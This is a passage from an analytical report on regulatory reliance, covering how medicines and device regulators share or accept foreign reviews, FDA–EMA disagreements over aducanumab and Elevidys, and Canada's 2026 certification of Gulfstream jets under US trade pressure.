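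The regulators divide the work by the modules of the Common Technical Document. Each regulator reviews the local information and the summaries for itself, but usually only one reviews each of the other modules. For the blood-pressure tablet, Switzerland might review the manufacturing data, Australia the animal studies and Canada the clinical trials. The other regulators comment on each assessment before the company receives the combined questions.

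According to the MHRA, the regulators agree on a joint timetable, but each makes its own decision, publishes its own summary and charges its own fee. Canada could therefore approve the tablet and Switzerland refuse it, even though both used the same assessments.

By the end of 2023, members had approved 60 new active substances through Access. One was faricimab, an eye drug sold as Vabysmo, which the MHRA licensed in May 2022. Dividing an application takes coordination, and members found it too slow for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, so they shared information about those instead. They have since opened the scheme to some drugs accepted for priority review, as a pilot, and updated the pilot's rules in June 2025.

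### Did reviews get faster, or did companies apply sooner?

Companies usually apply to the FDA first. Patients elsewhere wait for the company to apply to their own regulator and then for the review. The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science compared drugs inside and outside the two schemes on both measures, using decisions from 2019 to 2023. It compared Access drugs with all others and Orbis drugs with other cancer drugs. Skerritt and colleagues give the differences between the medians:

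| Regulator | Access: applied sooner by | Access: change in review time | Orbis: applied sooner by | Orbis: change in review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 days | 27 days shorter | 395 days | 23 days longer |
| Canada | 272 days | 5 days shorter | 165 days | 77 days shorter |
| Singapore | 347 days | 86 days shorter | 39 days | 94 days shorter |
| Switzerland | 257 days | 102 days shorter | 233 days | 120 days shorter |
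| Brazil | Not a member | Not a member | 90 days | 50 days longer |
| Israel | Not a member | Not a member | 75 days | 2 days longer |

Most of the gain came from earlier applications. Access members received applications 68 to 93 days after the FDA did, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. Adding medians gives a rough estimate that earlier application accounted for about 98 percent of the combined Access gain in Canada and about 72 percent even in Switzerland. Orbis shortened the review itself in Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, but reviews in Australia and Brazil took longer than those for other cancer drugs.

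Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, and Geneva University Hospital studied the agency's first two years in Orbis, RAPS reported. Companies applied to Swissmedic a median of 33 days after applying to the FDA for Orbis drugs and 168 days after for others. Reviews took 235.5 days for Orbis drugs and 314 for others. Earlier application accounted for 135 of the roughly 214 days saved. Agreement with the FDA was already high without joint review, with identical decisions on 82 percent of new active substances outside Orbis and 88 percent inside it.

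These comparisons probably overstate what the schemes achieved, because companies and regulators did not choose drugs for them at random. A company that chooses Access must be ready to apply in several countries with the same file, so one that is behind schedule will tend to stay out. Orbis favors drugs with a strong case for fast review. Large multinationals also tend to apply abroad sooner than small companies do. A better study would compare similar drugs from one company before and after it began using a scheme, or compare a new member with a similar regulator that did not join.

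Cancer drugs are also unusual in where companies seek approval for them. Craven (2026), in *Study*, reported on a *Health Affairs* study which found that companies applied to the FDA earlier and more often than to other major regulators, but that for cancer drugs they applied at similar rates to all of them. Orbis therefore covers drugs for which companies were already willing to apply widely. An equivalent scheme for other diseases might bring countries applications they would otherwise never get.

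Even in rich markets, companies do not apply for approval of many medicines. According to a report by the consultancy CRA, commissioned by the German drug industry, 193 of 526 medicines that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2025 had no EMA approval, mainly because companies had not applied. The industry has an interest in attributing the gap to conditions in Europe, but whatever the cause, faster reviews alone would do little to close it.

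When a company applies promptly, the length of the review matters more. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that first received fast-track approval in the United States. When the EMA also fast-tracked a drug, it received the application a median of 27 days after the FDA did, but its review took 419 days, compared with the FDA's 214. In Australia, the median gap before application was 324 days for fast-tracked drugs, and the review took another 394.

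In *PD199 Global Collaboration Post-Brexit*, Gassanova, Leong and Macaulay (2025) counted 21 products that the UK's MHRA had approved through the Orbis or Access schemes by November 2023. The MHRA approved them an average of 54 days before the EMA. But the British bodies that advise on whether the health service should pay for a drug took about 310 more days, so the earlier approval may have made little difference to many patients.

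### Obstacles to relying on foreign reviews

#### Confidential reports

The UK's MHRA accepts FDA approvals but requires unredacted reports, which are hard to obtain from the FDA. Few Japanese reports are available in translation. Skerritt and colleagues say the EMA has therefore become the main reference authority worldwide. In Pink Sheet's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*, the head of the procedure said that companies using the EMA's review can expect UK approval within 60 days, while those using other authorities' reviews may wait longer. Access to reports is not the only reason for this difference, since EU requirements are also closer to British ones.

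Skerritt and colleagues propose that when a drug's maker is also applying abroad, the FDA redact only secrets that belong to someone else. Two of the three authors work for Eli Lilly, a drug company that would benefit from easier approvals. But this proposal would also give relying regulators more evidence, and a company has little to lose by showing its secrets to a regulator that must keep them confidential.

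#### Different versions of the product

A foreign review is less useful when the product differs between countries. The Access Consortium tries to prevent such differences by requiring identical applications except for the local module. But some members want much more manufacturing data than others, and a company that finds this burdensome may leave those countries out or avoid the scheme.

Companies also have practical complaints. *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium* (Geraci, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2022 survey that trade associations in the five Access countries conducted among their members. Companies asked for predictable timetables and a single set of questions instead of a series arriving at different times. Many companies also organize their regulatory staff by region, which makes it awkward to run one application across four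 continents.

#### Fees and staff time

A regulator that depends on fees could lose income by charging less for reliance. If it does 60 full reviews a year at $300,000 each, and half of them move to a reliance route at $100,000 each, its income falls from $18 million to $12 million. It needs fewer review hours, but its laboratories and safety monitoring cost as much as before, and it still has to pay specialists for the drugs it reviews first. Orbis and Access avoid this problem by leaving national fees in place, so a company may pay several regulators for work that only one of them did.

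Reliance also creates work for the reference authority. EMA and the MHRA had to find staff to check product summaries for WHO's procedure, and the FDA has to coordinate Orbis. The FDA took a median of 215 days over Orbis drugs and 240 over other cancer drugs, but Orbis drugs had priority review, so coordination may still have added time.

#### Assessors who repeat the work

Some national regulators in WHO's procedure still reinspected the factory, retested samples or asked for technical information that other regulators had not required. They may sometimes have had good reasons, since a second look can find errors. But often the reason is probably that assessors are used to judging evidence themselves and feel exposed if they approve a medicine without doing so. Skerritt and colleagues consider assessors' willingness to accept foreign evaluations critical but hard for outsiders to measure.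 A regulator could test its own assessors' willingness by checking how many of their questions were already answered in the reference authority's report.

### Reliance for medical devices

Medical devices range from thermometers to pacemakers, and manufacturers update them often, so regulators face far more products and versions than they do with medicines. In Europe, independent organizations called notified bodies assess many devices on behalf of the authorities. A device regulator may therefore rely on one of these organizations rather than on another government agency. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs*, published in February 2026, explicitly allows for this.

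The playbook is guidance for regulators that want to start or improve a reliance program. It recommends that they first examine their own law, since they can often begin with what it already allows. In one example, a regulator can legally accept foreign factory audits but not foreign reviews of a device's technical file. The regulator recognizes the audits at once, shortens its own file reviews, and seeks a change in the law so that it can later recognize the foreign reviews too.

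Next, the regulator compares its system with that of a possible reference authority. Suppose country A is considering relying on country B, which does not require registration for its lowest-risk devices. A thermometer may then be on sale in B without any government assessment. A can still rely on B for moderate- and high-risk devices, but B has no assessment of the lowest-risk ones for A to use. A would miss this if it checked only whether a product was legally on sale in B.

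IMDRF's advice differs most from medicines practice in how it treats confidential information. IMDRF advises regulators to check first whether published decisions and the documents that manufacturers must supply are enough, because formal agreements to exchange secrets take a long time and the reference authority may not want one. This approach makes reliance possible for a small regulator that has little to offer in return. But a public summary may omit the doubts that reviewers raised, which are among the most useful parts of a full medicines report. Public information is probably adequate for a familiar device with a long safety record, but less so for a new implant.

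The playbook describes several national programs:

- Singapore offers a shorter review if a recognized authority has approved the device for essentially the same use. The company supplies proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file, and the regulator can ask for more.
- Brazil has an "optimized review" for devices essentially identical to ones approved by an authority it considers equivalent. The approval document must identify the device, its maker and its intended use.
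- Australia accepts approvals from authorities listed in its law, but audits some applications, depending partly on the type of device and its safety record abroad.

Regulators also share factory audits through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. A recognized auditing organization audits a manufacturer once against the requirements of all the participating countries. The regulators jointly recognize these organizations and assess them every year. Other countries can use the audit reports without helping to run the program. The program is more economical than the FDA's separate assessments of European drug inspectorates, but a careless auditing organization could mislead many regulators at once.

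IMDRF expects reliance to work better when it is voluntary and gives companies a concrete advantage, such as a shorter review. It also urges regulators to consult their own staff early and respond to their concerns, which might make staff less likely to repeat foreign reviews. The playbook contains no measurements of how much time any of these device programs has saved.

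## What duplicate review catches, and what shared review can miss

When a regulator relies on a foreign review, the protection it gives up depends on how often a second review finds errors the first one missed.

### A simple model of shared error

Call a product defective if a fully informed regulator would refuse it or insist on changes. For any defective product:

P(both authorities miss the defect) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first did)

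Suppose again that the first authority misses one defect in ten. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows any regulator's true miss rate.

| What the second authority does | Share of the first authority's misses that it repeats | Defects that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews independently, with the same 10% miss rate | 10% | 1% |
| Reviews the same data and the same summary | 60% | 6% |
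| Accepts the first authority's decision | 100% | 10% |

Most second reviews probably belong near the middle row. Both authorities review trials that the same company designed, ran and described, so a misleading description tends to mislead both, as it did with the 737 MAX. Adding reviewers who read the same summary helps less than giving one reviewer the raw data, a separate test or several more months of results.

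A second review also has drawbacks. Suppose companies submit 1,000 products, of which 50 are defective, and the first authority approves all 950 sound ones but misses five of the defective ones. A second authority that also misses 60 percent of those five will stop two defective products. To do so, it has to review 955 applications, or nearly 480 for each defective product it stops, and patients wait longer for every sound one. If it also wrongly refuses 1 percent of the sound products, patients there lose access to nine or ten of them.

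Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the products. Losing a tenth blood-pressure drug hardly matters if the review keeps out a drug that causes liver failure, but losing the only treatment for a fatal disease matters a great deal.

### How often the FDA and EMA disagree

Officials of the EMA and the FDA wrote the best-known comparison of the two agencies' decisions. *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications 2014-2016* (Kashoki and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 applications that both agencies had received. The agencies' first decisions agreed in 91 percent of cases, and agreement rose to 98 percent after companies resubmitted applications or asked for re-examination, according to a commentary by Paquet.

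*EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reported that the FDA initially declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, but later approved them all. For the myeloma drug Ninlaro, it was the EMA that initially refused approval and later granted it. The agencies had a lasting disagreement on only two drugs, corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, which were approved in Europe but not in the United States.

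Much of the early disagreement came from differences in procedure. The EMA can pause a review to ask the company for more data, while the FDA more often ended the first round with a refusal. Most of the FDA's later approvals came after companies submitted data that the EMA had already seen in its first review. The two agencies also raised very similar scientific objections to the same applications.

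According to the EMA, real differences between it and the FDA arose most often because the agencies disagreed about whether a drug worked, and next most often because they had received different clinical data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA saw extra trials or longer follow-up. With this evidence, the EMA was more likely than the FDA to grant a standard approval or approve a broader use.

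The study covers a short period and, as Paquet pointed out, leaves out important categories of biological medicines. Brennan noticed signs of more disagreement soon after that period. In 2018 the EMA's medicines committee gave negative opinions on two drugs that the FDA had approved the year before, and in 2019 it rejected Endari, a sickle cell drug. The FDA had approved Endari because patients taking it in a trial made fewer hospital visits for painful crises than those on a placebo. The committee concluded that the main study did not show this reduction.

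#### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Agreement of 98 percent does not show that one of the two reviews is redundant, because most applications are for sound products. Two competent agencies will approve those whether or not they would catch each other's mistakes.

In the earlier example, 5 percent of products are defective. If both agencies approve every sound product and their errors are fully independent, they will disagree about 18 percent of the defective products, or 0.9 percent of all applications, and agree on the other 99.1 percent. If one agency copies the other, they will agree on 100 percent. A study of 107 applications is too small to distinguish these cases, even though an independent second agency catches 90 percent of the first agency's misses and one that copies catches none.

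The EMA's Zaide Frias attributed the high agreement to years of dialogue and said that both agencies "evaluate applications independently". The agencies do make their own decisions, but their errors are unlikely to be statistically independent because both follow the same ICH guidelines, read the same trials and discuss them in joint working groups.

#### Later studies

The FDA compared its 2017–2020 decisions on generic drugs with the EMA's and found that the two agencies agreed on 95 percent of the applications both had received. The FDA did not check whether the companies had sent both agencies similar data.

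Regulators agree less often when the evidence is at an earlier stage. In 2022 RAPS reported that the FDA and EMA had agreed on nearly two-thirds of companies' requests for special support for promising drugs. These decisions concern a drug's potential, and the two programs have different criteria, so some of the disagreement doesn't come from how the agencies read evidence.

Two agencies can also approve the same medicine on different terms. *EMA VS FDA APPROVALS OF INNOVATIVE MEDICINES*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Seguier, Moya and colleagues, uses a commercial database to compare 1,035 uses of medicines that the EMA, the FDA or both had approved since 2021. Both agencies had approved only 29 percent of these uses. The other agency had not necessarily refused the rest, since companies may never have applied to it. Among the 300 uses that both had approved, the EMA's terms were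 narrower in 59 percent of cases and the FDA's in 24 percent. A third country that relied on the FDA would therefore often let doctors treat more kinds of patients than one that relied on the EMA.

*New drug submissions in Canada* instead started with drugs that Health Canada had rejected or whose makers had withdrawn them, and looked at what happened to them elsewhere. The EMA had reviewed ten of these drugs and approved six. Both regulators had considered the same information in five cases, and two of those drugs were withdrawn in Canada but approved in Europe. The sample is tiny, and the different outcomes don't show which regulator was right. But the results suggest that regulators agree much less often on doubtful drugs, where a second opinion is worth having, than the overall rates imply.

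#### Waiting for better data

A second review may help partly because it comes later. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined 36 cancer approvals that the FDA granted first, on preliminary evidence, between 2019 and 2023. Most of the supporting trials were small and had no comparison group. By January 2025 the EMA had approved 28 of the drugs, Australia 20 and Japan 15, though companies may not have applied for some of the missing approvals.

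In 24 cases the EMA used the same main trials as the FDA, but in 21 of these its results had a different cutoff date, typically about six months later. Six more months of data can show whether tumors that shrank have started growing again. In the model's terms, later data reduce the share of the first authority's misses that the second repeats, even if the second authority's reviewers are no better than the first's.

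Australia's reviews stayed closer to the FDA's. In 5 of the 18 Australian approvals with public review documents, the regulator matched the FDA on the type of approval, the trials, the patients analyzed, the measure of success and the data cutoff date. The study suggests that the regulator relied directly on the FDA's review in these cases. These reviews were no faster than the others, so Australia may have given up the benefit of later data without saving time.

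Getting this extra evidence makes patients wait. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that European approval came a median of 363 days after American approval. When a drug works, a year's delay can lead to deaths that studies of agreement rates don't include.

### Aducanumab: what counts as proof that a drug works

Biogen's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, clears amyloid beta, a protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2022) describes two main studies in more than 3,000 patients with early disease, which compared symptoms after 78 weeks on the drug or a placebo. The studies gave conflicting results.

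In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 1 against the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, with two abstentions. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned, BioWorld reported. The decision relied heavily on the fall in amyloid, rather than on evidence that patients declined more slowly, according to UK DRI's *European Medicines Agency recommends licence refusal for Alzheimer's drug aducanumab*.

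The EMA recommended refusal that December, citing the conflicting results and the risk of brain swelling and bleeding, which doctors might not be able to manage in ordinary practice (Alzforum, *European Regulators Turn Down Aduhelm; Price Drops*). Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application before the EMA had finished (EMA, *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aduhelm (aducanumab)*, 2022).

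The agencies therefore disagreed mainly about the standard of proof. The FDA accepted a change in the brain as a reasonable sign of future benefit, while the EMA wanted evidence of the benefit itself. They also differed over how much risk patients should accept for an uncertain gain.

Later events did not settle who was right. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit. In July 2025 the EMA re-examined the file for Kisunla, an Eli Lilly Alzheimer's drug that also clears amyloid, and reversed its earlier refusal (Moran, 2025, *CHMP rejects Sarepta’s Elevidys, changes mind on Lilly’s Kisunla*). The reversal shows that one agency can reach two conclusions about a borderline application within a few months, so some disagreements between agencies may have more to do with who reviewed the file than with any national standard. It doesn't vindicate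 aducanumab, which was a different drug with different trials.

### Elevidys: a disagreement inside the FDA as well

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys muscle and mostly affects boys. A single infusion gives muscle cells the instructions for making a shortened version of the protein they lack.

In the main trial, 125 children aged 4 to 7 received either Elevidys or a placebo. After a year, the two groups' movement scores differed by 0.65 points on a 34-point scale, which could easily be due to chance, according to the EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Elevidys (delandistrogene moxeparvovec)* (2025). Treated children produced the shortened protein, but the company could not link the amount they produced to better movement. The EMA recommended refusal in July 2025.

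A year earlier, the FDA had considered the same trial and reached the opposite decision. In June 2024 it extended its approval from boys aged 4 and 5 to most patients over 4, including those who could no longer walk. BioPharma Dive reported that three FDA review teams and two senior officials had recommended rejection. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA center that reviews gene therapies, overruled them.

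Marks found the trial's secondary results "compelling", including how quickly children could stand up. He argued that even a small benefit matters in a disease with so few treatments, and that patients waiting for something better would lose muscle they could never regain. The reviewers replied, correctly, that when a trial fails on its main measure, successes on other measures may be luck. A useless drug tested on ten unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of appearing to succeed on at least one.

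So the FDA's own reviewers reached much the same conclusion as the EMA from much the same evidence. The disagreement was about how much proof a desperate situation requires, and it was as much between Marks and his staff as between European and American regulators.

#### What happened to the patients

By June 2025 the FDA had received reports of two boys who could not walk and had died of acute liver failure after treatment. That November, the FDA (2025) added its most prominent type of warning to the label and withdrew the approval for patients who cannot walk. It also ordered the manufacturer to follow 200 patients for at least a year, with regular liver tests.

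The deaths support the FDA's overruled reviewers more than they support the EMA's refusal. The EMA had refused Elevidys because the trial did not show a benefit, not because of liver damage. The European application covered only children aged 3 to 7 who could walk, so approving it would not have licensed the drug for boys like the two who died. The FDA's reviewers had not predicted fatal liver failure either, but if the agency had followed their advice, fewer boys who could not walk would have received the drug. Insisting on evidence of benefit also protects patients from harms that nobody has discovered yet.

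The evidence on whether Elevidys works has since become somewhat more favorable. In January 2026 its maker, Sarepta, announced that treated boys scored 4.39 points higher on the movement scale after three years than untreated boys. Sarepta compared 52 treated boys with 73 from other studies, matching them on factors such as age and movement scores, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *New analysis tracks Elevidys outcomes 3 years after treatment*. An analyst told Clinical Trials Arena that the results strengthened the case for a long-term effect but would not soon change how many doctors prescribed the drug.

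A difference of 4.39 points is much larger than 0.65, but it is harder to interpret without a placebo group. Movement tests depend on effort, and boys who know they have had a gene therapy may try harder. The untreated boys may also have had different care. Elevidys may still slow the disease in boys who can walk. If it does, the EMA's decision is an example of wrongly refusing a product, as in the model.

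### When a reference authority weakens or changes course

If a country had relied on the FDA to approve Elevidys, its approval would have reflected the judgment of one official. This is a good reason to read the reference authority's reviews as well as its decision. The FDA published its staff's objections, so a foreign regulator that read them could have sided with the staff. Under recognition, the regulator would not have needed to read them.

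The FDA has changed a lot since then. Many staff left in 2025, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026. In October, RAPS reported that former heads of the agency had publicly criticized the mass firings and that some remaining staff feared a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs.

The FDA's policies have also been unstable. In June 2026 it reversed two notable decisions made under former top officials, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In November it shelved the commissioner's voucher program, which had offered very fast reviews for selected drugs, as RAPS's *Recon* reported. That month the White House also withdrew its nominee for commissioner at the last moment.

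None of this shows how many defects the FDA now misses, since a short-staffed agency may take longer over each review and still do it well. But under the model, a drop in quality would hurt countries that rely on the FDA's decisions more than countries that also do their own reviews. Suppose the FDA's miss rate doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The share of defects that go undetected would also rise from 10 to 20 percent in a country that accepted its decisions, but only from 1 to 2 percent in a country whose own independent review still missed one defect in ten.

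#### How other regulators have responded

Foreign regulators have publicly extended their ties with the FDA since its staff losses began. The EU now uses FDA inspections of factories in other countries, Japan has joined Project Orbis, and the FDA announced partnerships with two more foreign regulators in June 2026. No major regulator appears to have openly stopped accepting FDA reviews because of the changes.

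These agreements are weak evidence of how much other regulators trust the FDA now, because agreements like these take a long time to prepare. A regulator with doubts can also act on them without publicly breaking with the FDA, by asking companies more questions about FDA-approved drugs or giving more weight to the EMA's reports. Neither change would necessarily be visible to the public, and a regulator that criticized the FDA openly could lose access to confidential reviews.

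The FDA wants more reliance. In November 2026 it announced a program to help companies market their products in other countries, RAPS reported. Companies would benefit, and patients abroad might too, but the FDA would be encouraging other regulators to depend on its work while it is struggling to staff that work.

If a country approved a drug because the FDA did, and the FDA suddenly reverses its decision, the country has to find out whether new evidence or new leadership explains the change. New evidence, such as the liver deaths, is usually a good reason to follow the FDA, and a much better one than a new official's view of old evidence.

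### Should small regulators review drugs or monitor them?

A medicines authority with ten scientists that spends the year repeating FDA or EMA reviews will complete few of them and will probably find little that the larger agencies missed. It could instead rely on foreign reviews and have most of its staff monitor medicines already on sale for side effects, fake products, and tablets that have spoiled in a hot warehouse.

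Monitoring can detect harms that premarket review cannot, because the evidence does not exist yet at the time of review. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 500. Even if all 125 children in the Elevidys trial had received such a drug, the chance of seeing at least one death would have been only 22 percent. If none occurred, a second regulator reviewing the same trial would have no death to find. The Elevidys deaths came to light through reports from other trials and from ordinary use.

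But a small country has trouble detecting rare harms on its own. As in the Japanese bridging study described earlier, so few patients take the drug that a rare injury is unlikely to appear, and doctors may not connect a single case with the drug. For rare side effects, the authority depends on foreign reports, and its main task is to act on them quickly. It has a clearer advantage in detecting local problems such as counterfeits, poor storage, and reactions with medicines common in its own hospitals.

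Monitoring is also a poor way to find out that a drug does not work. A patient whose Alzheimer's disease worsens on a useless drug looks like any other patient with Alzheimer's disease, so the doctor has no unusual event to report. There were doubts about whether aducanumab and Elevidys worked, and only well-controlled trials could have resolved them. A country that approves such drugs on trust and relies on monitoring afterward may pay for them for years without learning whether they work.

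A small authority with ten scientists would probably do best to rely on foreign reviews for most products, put most of the effort saved into monitoring, and keep a few people for the doubtful cases. It can recognize many of these with little work from warning signs such as disagreement between the FDA and EMA, a main trial that failed or had no comparison group, or a senior official who overruled the reviewers. In the earlier example, suppose that 100 applications with such signs contained half of the defects the first authority missed. Reviewing only those would stop one bad product per 100 reviews, compared with one per 480 when the second authority reviews everything.

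That leaves the authority exposed to errors in applications that look routine. It could also review a few applications at random each year, but would probably catch few defects that way. In the example, about one approved product in 200 is defective, so a sample of 20 would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a defective one. The sample would be more useful for judging the reference authority's work, such as whether its reviewers still ask difficult questions and explain how they resolved them.

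The argument is different for the few large agencies that everyone else relies on. If the EMA began accepting FDA decisions, Europe would save money, but dozens of smaller countries could no longer compare the two agencies' decisions to see which drugs need a closer look. Those countries benefit from the duplication without paying for it. A third or fourth full review would add less, because any remaining defects would be ones that two capable agencies had already missed.

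## Trade pressure on regulators to accept foreign approvals

A second review may catch problems, but it also keeps the product off the market until it is finished. An airline or private owner cannot put a jet on the Canadian register without Canadian approval of its design, so the maker loses sales to any rival that already has that approval. If the rival is a local company, outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator is being cautious or protectionist, because in both cases a foreign product is waiting for a certificate.

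A regulator that is slow to accept foreign approvals may be protecting local producers, short of staff, or concerned about safety. A protectionist regulator would be slower with products that compete with local ones, whereas an understaffed one would be slow with everything. A regulator with a real safety concern should be able to name the requirement at issue and say what evidence would satisfy it. But a protectionist regulator can usually find a real requirement to cite, so a well-documented concern does not prove that safety is the motive.

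World Trade Organization rules are meant to limit protectionism without abolishing national review. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, approval procedures must not be stricter than necessary to give adequate confidence that a product complies. Members must give "positive consideration" to accepting each other's technical regulations as equivalent, but they can still refuse. A separate WTO agreement, which the United States and Canada have signed, applies these rules to aircraft certification.

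### Canada and the Gulfstream jets

On January 29, 2026, President Trump wrote that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally, and steadfastly refused" to certify four business jets from the American company Gulfstream: the G500, G600, G700 and G800. He said the United States was therefore "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada, and threatened a 50 percent tariff on them, according to Global News' *Can Trump decertify aircraft?* His main target was Bombardier, Gulfstream's rival near Montreal. The White House soon said the move would affect only new aircraft, which excluded the 2,955 Bombardier aircraft that ch-aviation counted on the US register.

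The FAA supported the complaint. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Backs Trump’s Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026) reported that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said he wanted "a level playing field" and questioned whether other countries devoted as many resources to American products as the FAA devoted to theirs. Two authorities could test such a complaint by publishing the staff hours and waiting times for approvals in each direction. The FAA also said it expected foreign authorities to accept its certifications, which goes much further than asking for equal effort.

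#### Ice in the fuel system

The known technical issue is that jet fuel contains small amounts of water, which can freeze on a long, cold flight and block the supply to the engines. This happened to a British Airways Boeing 777 in January 2008, and the plane landed short of the runway at Heathrow.

Gulfstream had not finished showing that the G700 and G800 were protected against fuel icing. In December 2023 the FAA published the company's request for a three-year partial exemption to give it time to develop and run a full-scale fuel system test, as Niles reported in *Fuel Icing Issue May Be Stalling G700/800 Canadian Certification*. The FAA granted the exemption and certified the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025. Gulfstream has until the end of 2026 to complete the work.

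Nigel Waterhouse, a certification specialist, told Global News that Canada was waiting for the FAA and Gulfstream to "finish the job", not refusing to approve the jets. Waiting was defensible. The FAA's decision to let the jets fly in the meantime was also defensible if the agency had good reason to think the risk was small for three years. Waterhouse said EASA had also approved the jets, so Canada was the most cautious of the three authorities.

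Ice may not explain the whole delay. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said in The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that the ice problem affected all four models, but the FAA's exemption names only the G700 and G800. The FAA had certified the G500 in 2018 and the G600 in 2019. Gradek also blamed retirements and staff transfers at Transport Canada, and its closer scrutiny of American designs since the 737 MAX crashes. Waterhouse suspected that few Canadian customers wanted a Gulfstream, which would have made the jets a low priority.

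Transport Canada said that it reviews all foreign and domestic aircraft to make sure they meet its requirements and can operate in Canada's climate. It did not directly answer when The Canadian Press asked whether it had delayed the jets to protect Bombardier.

#### Did the threat cause the approvals?

Transport Canada certified the Gulfstream G500 and G600 on February 15, seventeen days after Trump's post, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Approves Some Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). It certified the G700 and G800 on February 23. Newsday (2026) noted that the fuel test was still outstanding.

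The timing suggests that the threat influenced Canada's decision. The G500 had waited at least seven years since its FAA approval, and then Canada approved all four models in under four weeks. Waterhouse had not expected Canada to issue a certificate before Gulfstream finished the fuel work, and Gradek thinks the threat changed Canada's position. The department had also said it wanted to resolve the matter while "maintaining market access on both sides of the border", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). Market access is a natural aim for a government in a trade dispute, but it is irrelevant to whether a fuel system works.

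However, the transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said in early February that he did not interfere in certification, and after the approvals he denied that political pressure had influenced them. Nobody has produced an instruction to approve the jets or a reviewer's complaint about being overruled. The date of an FAA certificate also doesn't show when Gulfstream applied to Canada or how quickly it answered Canada's questions, so the review may already have been nearly finished.

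Pressure could also have sped up the work without lowering the standard, if managers moved engineers onto a low-priority file. That would be much less worrying than approving a jet that the engineers still doubted. The public evidence does not show which happened. A dated record of Canada's open questions could, because it would show whether Gulfstream supplied new evidence in February or the department closed its questions without any.

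The G700 and G800 approvals are hard to reconcile with the parliamentary committee's advice, after the 737 MAX crashes, that Transport Canada should resolve all significant concerns before validating a design. If the department regarded fuel icing as significant, it should have waited for the test or explained why an interim approval was safe.

#### Can a president decertify an aircraft?

The president has no direct legal way to revoke an aircraft's certificate. That power belongs to the FAA's administrator, under conditions set by Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Except in cases of noise violations, the administrator may revoke a certificate only after a reinspection or other investigation, and only after deciding that safety and the public interest require it. A trade grievance might count toward the public interest, but safety must also require the revocation.

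The administrator must tell the company the reasons and normally let it respond before acting. The company can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which isn't bound by the FAA's findings of fact, and afterward to the courts. An appeal normally suspends the order, but if the administrator declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The company has 48 hours to ask the board to review whether the emergency is real, and the board has five days to decide. An order without safety evidence might therefore stand for about a week before the board suspended it. This assumes the board would act independently, although the president appoints both its members and the administrator.

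The White House's promise to exempt existing aircraft would have made such an order even harder to defend, because if a design is dangerous, the thousands of aircraft already flying with it are dangerous too.

Trump's threat to decertify the aircraft "never materialized", as Shepardson and Lampert (2026) wrote in *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing US jobs*. An analyst quoted by The Canadian Press had warned that using a safety regulator for political purposes would "set a dangerous precedent". Even an empty threat may have some of that effect, because the next regulator with doubts about an American aircraft knows that acting on them could bring retaliation against its country.

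#### After the approvals

The approvals did not bring Bombardier lasting relief. Trade talks between the United States and Canada collapsed in August 2026, and Trump began to claim that Canada had blocked Gulfstream for ten years until he got involved. Even the G500 had held its FAA certificate for less than eight years, so a delay counted from FAA certification could not have lasted ten.

On September 7 Trump declared that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States unless it built aircraft there, according to Reuters' *Trump says Canada’s Bombardier cannot sell in US unless it builds there* (2026). Canada had by then approved every jet on his list, and he was now demanding US production instead of certification. It was unclear how he could stop deliveries of aircraft the FAA had approved. Later that month his administration banned imports of various Canadian drinks, dairy products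 and motorcycles, but the ban did not cover Bombardier.

Trump dropped the threat in October, after Kansas politicians told the White House about Bombardier's 1,500 workers in Wichita. Concern about those jobs ended the dispute, and the safety of either company's jets played no part. Reuters' *Bombardier raises 2026 free cash flow forecast on strong private jet demand* (2026) reported that Bombardier delivered 33 aircraft in the third quarter, one fewer than a year earlier, and raised its cash flow forecast.

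### Trade deals that promise acceptance

In the Gulfstream dispute, the United States wanted approval of four particular aircraft. In several trade deals it has asked for something broader, a promise to accept American approvals or standards for whole classes of products, including ones that do not exist yet. Partners agreed partly to get lower tariffs than Washington had threatened. These are the main terms of five official texts from 2025:

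| Partner and text | What the partner accepts | Does the United States promise the same in return? |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, joint statement, July | FDA certificates and marketing authorizations for medicines and medical devices; vehicles built to US safety and emissions standards | No |
| EU, joint statement, August | US vehicle standards | Yes, as an intention on both sides |
| Japan, US executive order, September | US-made passenger cars certified to US safety standards, without further tests | No |
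| Argentina, joint statement, November | FDA certificates and marketing authorizations for medicines and medical devices; vehicles built to US safety and emissions standards | No |
| South Korea, joint fact sheet, November | Any number of vehicles built to US safety standards, where the limit had been 50,000 | No |

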